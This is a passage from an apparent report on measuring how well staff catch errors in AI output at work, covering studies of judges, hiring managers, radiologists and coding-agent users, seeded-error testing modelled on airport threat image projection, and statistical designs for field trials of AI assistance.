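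Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these employees produced more per hour, so the managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work. This suggests that many exceptions were mistakes or favours, though managers who make many exceptions may differ from the others in ways the data do not show.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again and recommends release or detention, but judges often override it.

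A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 70%, for example, the algorithm would release the 70% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who has useful information that the algorithm lacks should end up with less misconduct than the algorithm would.

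On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher with the judges' overrides of the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones.

### Why laboratory and field results seem to disagree

Almog reads the evidence from hiring, courts and radiology as a sign that professionals use AI recommendations too little, but the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study followed wrong suggestions most of the time. A manager who had read only one of the two might try to make staff more sceptical when they already reject too much good advice, or encourage them to rely on AI more when they already follow too much bad advice.

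The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced radiologists also chose the wrong category for about 20% of the images that came with a correct suggestion. If their habits stayed the same and only 2% of suggestions were wrong, in 1,000 cases they would make about 199 mistakes when the suggestion was correct and 16 when it was wrong. Researchers measuring their overall accuracy in a field study would conclude that the radiologists should follow the AI more, even though they would still miss 80% of its errors.

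Not all experiments find over-reliance. In an interview in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025), the economist Alex Moehring describes an experiment with more than 225 radiologists who gave the AI's assessments too little weight. They became more accurate when the AI was confident, but less accurate when it was uncertain. Moehring attributes this to the radiologists treating the AI's opinion as new evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. The findings therefore don't divide simply into laboratory and workplace results, but four other differences could still contribute to the contrast.

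**Private information.** People at work often have information that the algorithm lacks, which gives them a reason to disagree with it. A radiologist in an experiment usually has little information that the AI lacks. This would explain why overrides are common in the field, but not why so many of them are bad. Private information can improve decisions, but people don't always use it well. In the court study, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

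**Selection of cases.** Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date, or how long a rejected job applicant would have stayed. Angelova and colleagues address this problem for defendants by using their almost random assignment to judges. Lenient judges release people whom stricter ones would have jailed, which helps to show how such people behave. Without that information, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on the method, though several versions of the method gave similar results.

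The hiring study has a harder problem, because its data do not include job offers. If three green applicants turn a company down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the data will look as if the manager ignored the test. A workplace that good applicants avoid may also lose its employees quickly, which would link exceptions to short stays even if the manager judged every applicant perfectly. Hoffman and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing managers at the same location, but cannot remove it.

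**Incentives** can push people towards an algorithm as well as away from it, so they cannot explain a general tendency to under-rely on algorithms in the field. Albright, an economist, studied bail decisions where judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. A likely reason is that a judge who follows the recommendation takes less of the blame if something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. In the online labour experiment, being observed made people follow the AI less.

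**Older and weaker tools.** People have good reason to ignore a poor tool. The hiring test was only modestly predictive. Among employees who had left, those rated green had stayed only 12 days longer than those rated yellow. That gap probably understates the test's value, because managers may have hired yellow applicants only when they seemed unusually promising. A poor tool explains the court results less well. The courts' algorithm just adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, but it predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

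The form of the advice may matter more than its accuracy. The judges saw two scores and a recommendation, and the child welfare teams saw a number. In Anthropic's trial, Claude argued for its option, and the analysts usually chose it. None of the field studies here involved a system that could answer objections, so a company using one that can should be cautious about assuming that its staff will resist it as judges resist a score.

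### Which patterns recur

The most consistent pattern is partial reliance. In Allegheny County, investigations matched the risk scores more closely once workers could see them, and judges released far fewer defendants just above the point where the recommendation changed to detention. But both groups still often disagreed with their tools. A laboratory finding that people either ignore AI or follow it blindly would be a poor prediction for both workplaces.

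Another recurring finding is that agreement with a tool is a bad measure of how well people use it. One child welfare trial found fewer injuries but no increase in investigations of high-scoring children. Elsewhere, better and worse judges overrode their algorithm at similar rates, so a company that tracks only its override rate could not tell the better judges from the worse ones.

Useful independent information appears to help in both child welfare and the courts. This pattern is more tentative because no study randomly assigned who received the extra information. For the accounts office, it suggests that a clerk who can open the original invoice and purchase order is in a better position than one who sees only the AI's summary.

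Experience is a less dependable safeguard than the laboratory studies suggest. It protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in two experiments, though one had only three people in each group. But the better judges had no more years of experience than the worse ones. Judges may learn less from experience, since they never find out what the people they jailed would have done if released.

Several other findings rest on a single study. Only the Allegheny fault shows staff discounting wrong scores in live work, and its evidence on wrong flags comes from 41 reports. The claim that a tenth of judges can beat an algorithm comes from one city. MASAI is large and randomised, but it tested only one way of combining AI and radiologists, in one country's screening programme.

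None of these field studies provides a detection rate like the clerk's 7 out of 10. MASAI measured cancers found, the hiring study measured how long employees stayed, and the court study measured misconduct after release. Even in Allegheny County, the researchers knew which scores were wrong but not which investigations were unnecessary. Managers can use these studies to judge whether a tool is worth having, or whether its users tend to override it too often, but they will usually have to measure for themselves what share of the AI's errors their staff catch.

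## Measuring the quality of oversight during ordinary work

Most companies that use AI can already see how often staff accept its output, how often they change it and how long they take. But none of these figures measures the share of errors that staff catch. If 98% of a system's outputs are correct, a clerk who accepts 98% of them may have rejected every wrong output, or may have rejected only correct ones and caught no errors.

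A person can record a decision without making a judgement. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring manager who weighs up the successful applicants' answers but rejects others with a click because an automated system scored them low. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, although a person made each one.

An acceptance rate is more informative once the company knows the error rate, because staff can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they change. If 2% of amounts are wrong and a clerk accepts 99.5% of all amounts, the clerk has changed 5 in every 1,000 and caught at most 5 of the 20 errors, or 25%. ICO's *Human review* also recommends logging every override with the reason for it. Since there are few overrides, a colleague can quickly re-check them to find out how many were justified, but the log doesn't include the errors that staff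 accepted.

Review times can similarly show that a check was inadequate, but not that it was thorough. A clerk who approves an invoice in two seconds has not compared it with the order, but one who takes five minutes may have checked it carefully or may have been on the phone.

### Feeling vigilant, acting vigilant and catching errors

Asking staff how well they checked doesn't solve the problem either. *Looks Fine to Me*, the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, separated three easily confused kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as reading the code or running their own test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the error.

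Each of the 36 participants completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. In the remaining two, the code visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

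Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues give no comparable rate for the visible failures, which participants could hardly overlook because the code had to pass the checks before they could move on. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for the unfixed defects as for the fixed ones, at 4.12 against 4.30 in the first half of the session.

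Visible effort was also a poor measure of oversight quality. Participants nearly always ran more than the compulsory checks, but many of their extra checks could not have exposed the defect.

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
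| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways.) In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Some of these measures, such as self-rated thoroughness, could work in an office. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their own thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher (out of 5) for the one they fixed. The rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a company could use it to see when a clerk is checking less thoroughly than usual, but not to decide which of two clerks is more careful. I doubt clerks would keep rating themselves honestly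 if a manager read the ratings.

Time is easier to record. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so an office should measure the time up to the first verdict and, again, compare each person's results with their own. Counting keystrokes could be misleading. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who did not fix it. Eye movements, heart measurements and breathing did not reliably distinguish the two groups, so there is no case yet for putting sensors on staff.

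For invoices, the most useful behavioural measure would be whether the clerk opened the document that could have revealed the error. This would not give a detection rate, because people can misread the evidence in front of them, as participants did in five cases in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### Four ways to find the errors that staff missed

To calculate a detection rate, a company has to identify the wrong outputs, including those that staff accepted. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this kind of test with a checklist. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists, but not that either makes oversight effective. Testing whether people catch errors takes time and research skills, and it is unclear how often a company should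 repeat the test as the system and its staff change. Some errors also lack a clear definition. For example, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so a company must choose one before it can count unfair outputs.

| Method | Main cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent re-review of a random sample | Staff time, nearly all of it spent on correct outputs | The second reviewer misses the same hard errors |
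| Later outcomes, such as complaints | Months of waiting | Only errors that somebody noticed and reported |
| Natural faults | Working out what the system showed at the time | One kind of error, possibly in unusual cases |
| Seeded errors | Making realistic errors and removing them safely | Planted errors differ from real ones and make errors more common |

The most direct method is to have a second reviewer check the same work. This reviewer should not see the first person's verdict and, where possible, should work from the original documents without the AI's output. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in the sample and the clerk catches 70. A second reviewer who finds 80% of errors, whether or not the clerk caught them, will find 56 of those 70 and 24 of the other 30. The clerk caught 56 of the reviewer's 80, which gives the correct detection rate of 70% even though the reviewer missed 20 errors.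 But errors that are hard for one person are usually hard for another, which makes the estimate too high. If the reviewer finds 65 of the clerk's 70 and only 15 of the other 30, the estimate is 65 out of 80, or 81%.

False alarms distort the result in the opposite direction, and they matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The clerk catches 50, and the second reviewer finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the correct outputs, which adds 99 errors that do not exist. The clerk then seems to have caught 50 of 199 errors, or 25%, when the true figure is 50%. Somebody therefore has to settle every disagreement before anyone calculates a rate.

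Later outcomes take little work to collect because suppliers and customers report the errors, but they choose which ones to report. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid but may keep quiet if they are overpaid. If the clerk catches 10 of 20 errors and half of the other 10 are overpayments that nobody reports, the company will count 15 errors and calculate a detection rate of 67% instead of 50%. Some outcomes never appear at all, such as how well a rejected job applicant would have done the job.

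A natural fault shows how people respond to real errors when nobody has told them to expect a test. One example is the database error that gave child protection staff wrong risk scores. A company cannot schedule such a fault, but it can prepare by keeping a copy of each output exactly as staff saw it. Without that copy, nobody can later tell whether a clerk corrected a wrong output or never saw it.

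### How many errors a measurement needs

The number of errors required depends on the detection rate, *d*, and the margin of error, *m*. At 95% confidence, and assuming that each catch is independent of the others, it is:

errors needed = 1.96² × *d* × (1 − *d*) / *m*²

Estimating a detection rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires a sample of about 385 errors (3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025). If 1% of outputs are wrong, a company has to re-review about 38,500 cases to find that many. At 3 minutes each, that takes 1,925 hours, roughly a year's full-time work for one person.

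Routine audits sample too few decisions to collect 385 errors quickly. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published a self-assessment list for human oversight called *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It recommends analysing a set share of logged decisions and gives 10% as an example. Suppose six clerks each handle 200 invoices a week. A 10% sample would be 120 invoices containing an average of 1.2 errors, so collecting 385 errors would take more than six years.

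A company can halve the work by sampling only the outputs that staff accepted, because the log already identifies every output they changed and a colleague can re-check all of those. If half the errors get through, about 19,200 accepted outputs are enough, provided the company has enough changed outputs on record to leave little doubt about how often staff catch errors. This is still far too many for most offices.

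Seeded errors avoid the problem because the company knows where they are, so nobody has to re-review thousands of correct invoices. If 3% of the six clerks' invoices contain a seeded error, the clerks together will see 36 a week and reach 385 in about 11 weeks.

Both calculations treat the 385 errors as independent, which is reasonable if the company only wants to know about these six clerks. To predict how other clerks would do, it needs data from more clerks as well as more errors. If differences between clerks account for 5% of the variation in catches (an invented figure), 385 errors spread over six clerks give about as much information as 93 independent errors, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 10.

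### Threat image projection in airports

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Guns and bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that a security officer (a screener) could work for years without seeing one. Threat image projection (TIP) therefore adds stored X-ray images of such items to the images of real bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system shows whether the item was a projection. The share of projections a screener finds is the hit rate, which is a detection rate for seeded errors. The idea predates its use at airports, and Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

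Airports typically add a false threat image to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport that did this for 2.9% of bags. The data covered about 1.2 million false images and 728 screeners. To find out whether the hit rate, the share of false images that screeners detected, reflects real ability, they compared it with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in baggage.

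Screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the projections. Those who did better on projections also did better in the covert tests, and a projection hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing. Projections were therefore useful for comparing people, or one year with the next, but they overstated how many real threats screeners would find. Similarly, an office that catches 90% of its planted errors may catch a smaller share of the AI's errors.

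One reason for the gap is that many projections look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images and found that 34% of projections had a visible flaw or showed something implausible. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those onto bags, so whether a stored image looked convincing could depend on where it was projected.

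Staff can also learn the tests. The average hit rate at Buser and colleagues' airport rose over the four years, but the data cannot show whether screeners became more skilled, came to recognise the images, or both. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, partly because a test that nearly everyone passes can no longer distinguish between screeners.

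### Planting errors in an office

A realistic planted error for the accounts office would be one the system has actually made, such as reading a smudged 3 as an 8 or taking the subtotal for the total. The mix of errors matters as much as the realism of each one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 9 of 12 silent defects in the refund task but only 1 of 12 in a task about overlapping class times. A company that planted only one of these defects could have reported a rate of either 75% or 8%, depending on which it chose.

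Random re-review can show what mix of easy and hard errors the AI makes, so that the detection rates for planted errors can be weighted to match. Suppose half the planted errors are easy and half are hard, and clerks catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 50%. If a small re-review finds that only 10% of the AI's own errors are easy, the estimated detection rate for real errors is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26%. A few dozen real errors are enough to estimate the mix roughly, but too few to measure the detection rate directly.

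Planting more errors gives an answer sooner, but it also makes errors more common, which can raise the detection rate through the prevalence effect. In an office with a 1% error rate, planting errors in another 3% of invoices quadruples the number the clerks encounter. The measured detection rate might then fall if the company stopped planting errors. Airports accept this because they never intend to stop, and because raising vigilance is one of the purposes of projection. A company that wants to know its ordinary detection rate should plant fewer errors over a longer period.

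Frequent tests also make people suspicious. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the session, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though they were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory checks. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement, but an office that announces each result may be measuring how people behave just after a test.

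Immediate feedback can also lead people to dismiss real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projection. Similarly, a clerk who flags a real error and learns that nobody planted it could assume there is no error. The message should therefore include a request to continue the check.

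Every planted error must also be removed before it does any harm. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who found a projection had to examine the bag again without it, because the false item may have drawn attention away from a real one. In the accounts office, the software should hold the payment, restore the AI's original amount after the clerk's verdict and send the invoice back for a proper check. If colleagues can copy the false amount into a budget before then, the company should test people on copies of old invoices instead. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only when this will not affect individuals or make the operators perform worse, which rules out a false drug dose in a live patient record.

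Staff can agree to such tests without knowing when they will happen. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) used projections in a four-month study of how long screeners can work without a break. They explained the study in person and in writing, and obtained every screener's consent. They had every bag with a projection screened again, and the aviation authority required them to stop at once if security was at risk. Consent means less when an employee fears the consequences of refusing, so people should be able to decline without their manager finding out.

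### When a measurement becomes a punishment

The hit rates that help researchers can also cost screeners money. The EU requires extra training for screeners who fall below a minimum, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the score. When there are few tests, chance alone can produce a low score. Suppose an office plants 10 errors a month for each clerk and retrains anyone who catches fewer than 6. A clerk with a true detection rate of 70% will miss that minimum in about 15% of months, and has an 86% chance of missing it at least once in a year.

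Buser and colleagues calculated how many projections a fair score requires. They used reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. If a score has reliability *r*, a score based on *k* times as many tests has a reliability of:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, and reaching it took 93 projections per screener in the first half-year. A score that has consequences for someone should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 projections in the first half-year. By the last half-year, when most screeners had high hit rates and differed little, it would have taken 728, more than any screener had seen. If clerks differed as much as the screeners did at the start, a clerk who meets six planted errors a week would need about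 60 weeks to get a score with a reliability of 0.9.

Penalties can also distort the data, because a clerk who fears blame for a missed error has a reason to flag every doubtful amount. Projection data often can't show whether this is happening. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,482 screeners' results at a noisy checkpoint and in a quiet remote room. The hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the quiet room, which meant 8.7% fewer misses. But the airport had no record of false alarms, so Latscha and colleagues could not tell whether screeners saw better there or were more willing to stop a bag when no passengers were waiting. An office should therefore check how often its staff change correct amounts, as well as how often they catch errors.

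The EDPS advises organisations to respond to failures by looking for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. If all six clerks miss the same planted error, the screen layout or the time allowed is a more likely cause than carelessness. It is safest for someone outside the line of management to hold the individual results and give managers only group figures. Faas and colleagues took a similar precaution in their study of university tutors. None of the researchers belonged to the team that ran the course, so that the tutors could speak openly.

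### What to log with each decision

To find out why staff miss errors, the company has to record the conditions in which they made each decision, because it cannot work out the reasons from a detection rate for a whole year.

| Context | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open tasks | Unfinished work when the person opens the output | Some of their attention may stay on it |
| Time since the last switch | Minutes since the person changed to this kind of task | Separates the first check in a batch from the rest |
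| Queue length | Outputs waiting, and the estimated minutes of work they contain | The number waiting can misstate the workload |
| Time into the shift | Minutes since the shift began and since the last break | Detection may fall as people tire |
| Prior exposure | Outputs reviewed so far with this version of the system, and when the person last learned of an error | Separates long experience from a recent surprise |

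These conditions need to be in the same record, because one may matter only in combination with another. Buser and colleagues' 2023 paper describes an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez in which the hit rate stayed steady when screeners worked slowly. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. In the four-month study, where screeners worked for up to an hour, the hit rate also fell over time only under a heavy load. The decline might not have shown in a log that recorded time but not workload.

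How recently a person noticed an error may also affect whether they catch the next one. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the finding isn't reliable yet, but it is a reason to record when a person last noticed an error.

Software should record working conditions, such as queue length, when the person opens the output, before the check can affect them. A difficult invoice takes longer to check, and the queue grows in the meantime. If the software measured the queue when the person gave a verdict, it could look as if the long queue had slowed the check, when the queue had grown because the check was slow. Even with a good log, only random assignment of conditions can rule out other explanations, such as harder invoices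 arriving on busy days.

Daily totals are too coarse for this purpose. Latscha and colleagues knew how many bags each screener had examined in a day, but not how many at the checkpoint and how many in the remote room. They had to exclude every day on which a screener had worked in both places, which removed about 30% of their projection data. Their records also included impossible workloads of up to 86 bags a minute and sessions that were too long, probably because a screener had forgotten to log out. An office can find errors like these by having someone observe a few clerks for a day and comparing the observer's notes with the log.

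## Designing a field experiment that isolates each difference

A log alone cannot separate the effect of busy days from that of harder invoices, so a company has to assign working conditions at random. It also has to run the experiment long enough to learn about the effects of long use. Researchers seldom run such experiments. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Maggie Wang and Mike Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of people making repeated decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed as people used the algorithm more, or lasted after they lost access to it. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used made-up cases. The median trial had 89 participants, and the median number of decisions per person was 28.

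These counts are approximate. An AI tool searched the literature and classified the trials, and Wang then corrected its answers by hand, including 36 about whether a trial had dealt with repeated use.

### Four effects of AI assistance

A clerk's accuracy on a given day may depend on whether they have the AI that day and whether they had it before. *Y*(past, now) is the average accuracy for each combination, with 1 for AI and 0 for no AI. For example, *Y*(0, 1) is the average accuracy of clerks who are using the AI for the first time today. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing these averages on the same date.

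In the invented example below, accuracy is 80% for clerks who have never had the AI, 88% on first use, 84% after long use and 76% when long-time users lose it.

| Effect | Symbol | Definition | Example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global: long use against never | τ | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Immediate: first use against never | δ | *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 88 − 80 = +8 |
| Habituation: long use against first use | Δ | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1) | 84 − 88 = −4 |
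| Skilling: just after losing the AI, against never | λ | *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because first-use accuracy cancels out:

τ = [*Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)] + [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1)] = δ + Δ

Here that is 8 − 4 = 4 points. Nobody has had time to habituate in a first session, so a first-session study measures only the immediate effect. Its estimate for this company would be 8 points, twice what the company will get.

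Turning the AI off for a day would also lead the company to overestimate how much the AI helps. Accuracy would fall 8 points, from 84% to 76%, but 4 of those points would reflect skill that the clerks have lost since the AI arrived.

The company can also use the signs of the effects to decide what to do. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, as here, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training or showing the AI's advice only where it is most likely to help. If the signs are reversed, say −3 and +7, people do worse at first and then learn, so a single-session study would lead the company to reject a useful system. Practice on old invoices could get people through the early period before they handle real payments.

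The comparison needs first-time users at every date because the effect can change over time for reasons other than habituation. Suppose the global effect falls from +8 points in January to +4 in June, and clerks who first get the AI in June gain 5 points. Three of the four lost points must then have another cause, such as simpler invoices that clerks read well unaided, and habituation accounts for the remaining point.

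None of these figures is a detection rate, because clerks without the AI have no AI errors to catch. But the company can run the AI in the background on those clerks' invoices, record what it would have shown them, and repeat the comparisons using only the invoices that the AI misread. If clerks get 80% of those right unaided, 60% on first use and 40% after long use, the AI is causing them to make errors, and more of them over time, even if their overall accuracy is rising.

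### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, a trial needs people in all four situations at the same time. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) addresses a similar problem, in which the effect of an intervention, such as a promotional email, is large at first and fades as people get used to it. Its design staggers people's start dates. Wang and Baiocchi add people who stop on staggered dates, people who always have the AI and people who never do. They call this design a stepped double wedge because a chart of who has the AI shows one set of steps for starting and another for stopping.

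In a hypothetical example, a company divides a three-month trial with 60 clerks into one-month periods and lists the six possible schedules. Software then randomly assigns each clerk to a schedule and turns the AI on and off accordingly.

| Schedule | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | 11 |
| Never | – | – | – | 13 |
| Start in month 2 | – | AI | AI | 10 |
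| Start in month 3 | – | – | AI | 11 |
| Stop in month 2 | AI | – | – | 7 |
| Stop in month 3 | AI | AI | – | 8 |

In month 2, the analyst averages the clerks' results within each of four groups. The 19 clerks on "Always" and "Stop in month 3" have had the AI throughout, while the 24 on "Never" and "Start in month 3" have never had it. The 10 who have just started using the AI show how accurate people are on first use, and the 7 who have just stopped show how well people do after losing it. The four effects are differences between these averages.

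The analyst repeats this in month 3 with the clerks who start or stop then. The 17 who changed in month 2 no longer fit any of the four situations, because they are neither new to their present condition nor have been in it from the start. Only the 24 of the 60 clerks on "Always" and "Never" still contribute to the global effect. A company that cares only about that effect would do better to give half its clerks the AI for the whole trial and the other half no AI.

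The group sizes come from Wang and Baiocchi's "minimax" formula, which keeps the combined error of the four estimates as small as possible in the worst case. I rounded them to whole clerks. "Never" is the largest group because three of the four effects use it as their baseline.

The design needs one adjustment for an office. Wang and Baiocchi assume one decision per period, so the first period with the AI captures only first use. A clerk who handles 800 invoices a month is a first-time user for only a small part of that month. The company should therefore calculate the immediate effect from the first two days after the AI is turned on, and compare all the groups on those same days. Ten clerks would review about 800 invoices in two days, and if 3% contained a seeded error, they would see only 24 of these errors. The trial could therefore measure accuracy on first use fairly well, but not error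 detection.

### Randomising decisions, people or teams

A simpler design would have the software show the AI's reading on each invoice with 50% probability. Each clerk would then work both with and without the AI, so differences in skill between clerks would largely cancel out. Researchers randomised individual decisions in 52 of the 274 trials. But this method assumes that seeing the AI's reading on one invoice does not change what the clerk does on the next.

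Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question that assumption using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers and none for those with odd numbers. Raji and Liu argue that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who has a score for only half the cases may ignore it in all of them. In one of their models, the judge follows the score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half the cases will find no effect, even though the judge would follow every score once the court used the tool in all cases.

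In their other models, a judge becomes less responsive after seeing many wrong scores, or more high-risk warnings than the judge can act on. These are theoretical possibilities. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the researchers who analysed the Wisconsin trial tested for carry-over between cases and found none, though the test may have been too weak to detect it.

In the invoice example, carry-over would make the trial overstate the benefit of full use. Suppose clerks see the AI on half their invoices and develop half the habituation and half the loss of skill that full use would bring. Their accuracy is then 88 − 2 = 86% with the AI and 80 − 2 = 78% without it. The trial would show a benefit of 8 points, although full use would bring only 4. Running the trial for longer wouldn't help, because the clerks would never experience either full use or no use.

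Wang and Baiocchi derive the same kind of bias for three patterns of behaviour: growing agreement with the AI, growing dismissal of it, and learning when to trust it. They assume no loss of skill. In a long trial that shows the AI on a share *p* of decisions, the estimate differs from the true global effect by:

bias = −(1 − *p*) × Δ

If *p* is one half and the habituation effect is −4, the trial overstates the benefit by 2 points. When people are learning to use the AI well, the habituation effect is positive and the trial understates the benefit.

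A biased trial can come closer to the truth than an unbiased one with too few people. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who came to agree with the AI more as they used it. If full use raised agreement by 20 percentage points, the stepped double wedge needed about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately overall than randomising decisions did. If full use raised agreement by 10 points, it needed about 833, and few accounts departments are that large. However, randomising decisions offers no straightforward way to separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects, no matter how many people take part.

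Raji and Liu point to a compromise that economists use to study programmes for job seekers. The company randomly assigns each clerk a share of invoices on which to see the AI, perhaps 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and then randomly chooses which invoices those are. If the apparent benefit changes with the share, a clerk's decisions on some invoices are affecting decisions on others, and the clerks with the highest share give the best estimate of the benefit under full use.

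The most common approach, used in 189 of the trials, is to randomise individuals. Each person then works under only one condition, but colleagues still talk to each other. Only 11 trials randomised whole groups of decision-makers, such as clinics or teams. Randomising groups is better where people share tips, check each other's work or compete for something scarce, such as a supervisor's time. However, each team then provides much less statistical information than the same number of individually randomised people would.

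### What repeated decisions by one person are worth

When the company randomises people, one clerk's decisions do not count as independent, just as 385 planted errors spread over six clerks counted for only about 93. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With 50 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. A trial in which 40 clerks make 2,000 decisions in total therefore provides about as much information as 580 independent decisions (2,000 / 3.45).

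| Clerks | Decisions each | Total decisions | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 771 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,667 |

Collecting ten times as many decisions from the same 40 clerks raises the effective sample size only from 580 to 771. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, it can never exceed 40 / 0.05 = 800. Spreading the original 2,000 decisions over 400 clerks nearly triples the original 580. A company with a fixed budget should recruit more people before it extends the trial, unless it needs the extra months to observe habituation.

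The same formula applies to teams. If 60 clerks work in 12 teams of five, and team-mates' results correlate at 0.1, they count as 60 / 1.4, or about 43 independent clerks. The stepped double wedge would leave only two teams on each of its six schedules, so a trial of teams should use fewer schedules.

A high correlation within groups loses little information when the groups are small. In the field experiment described below, Farach, Cambon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between colleagues who worked in pairs. Many of the individual documents they analyzed came from people whose partner had not submitted one, so the design effect was only 1.05, and the 210 documents gave as much information as 200 independent ones.

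### Varying one feature of the work

To test whether switching, batching or a watching manager changes oversight, the company can randomise that feature and leave everyone's AI in place.

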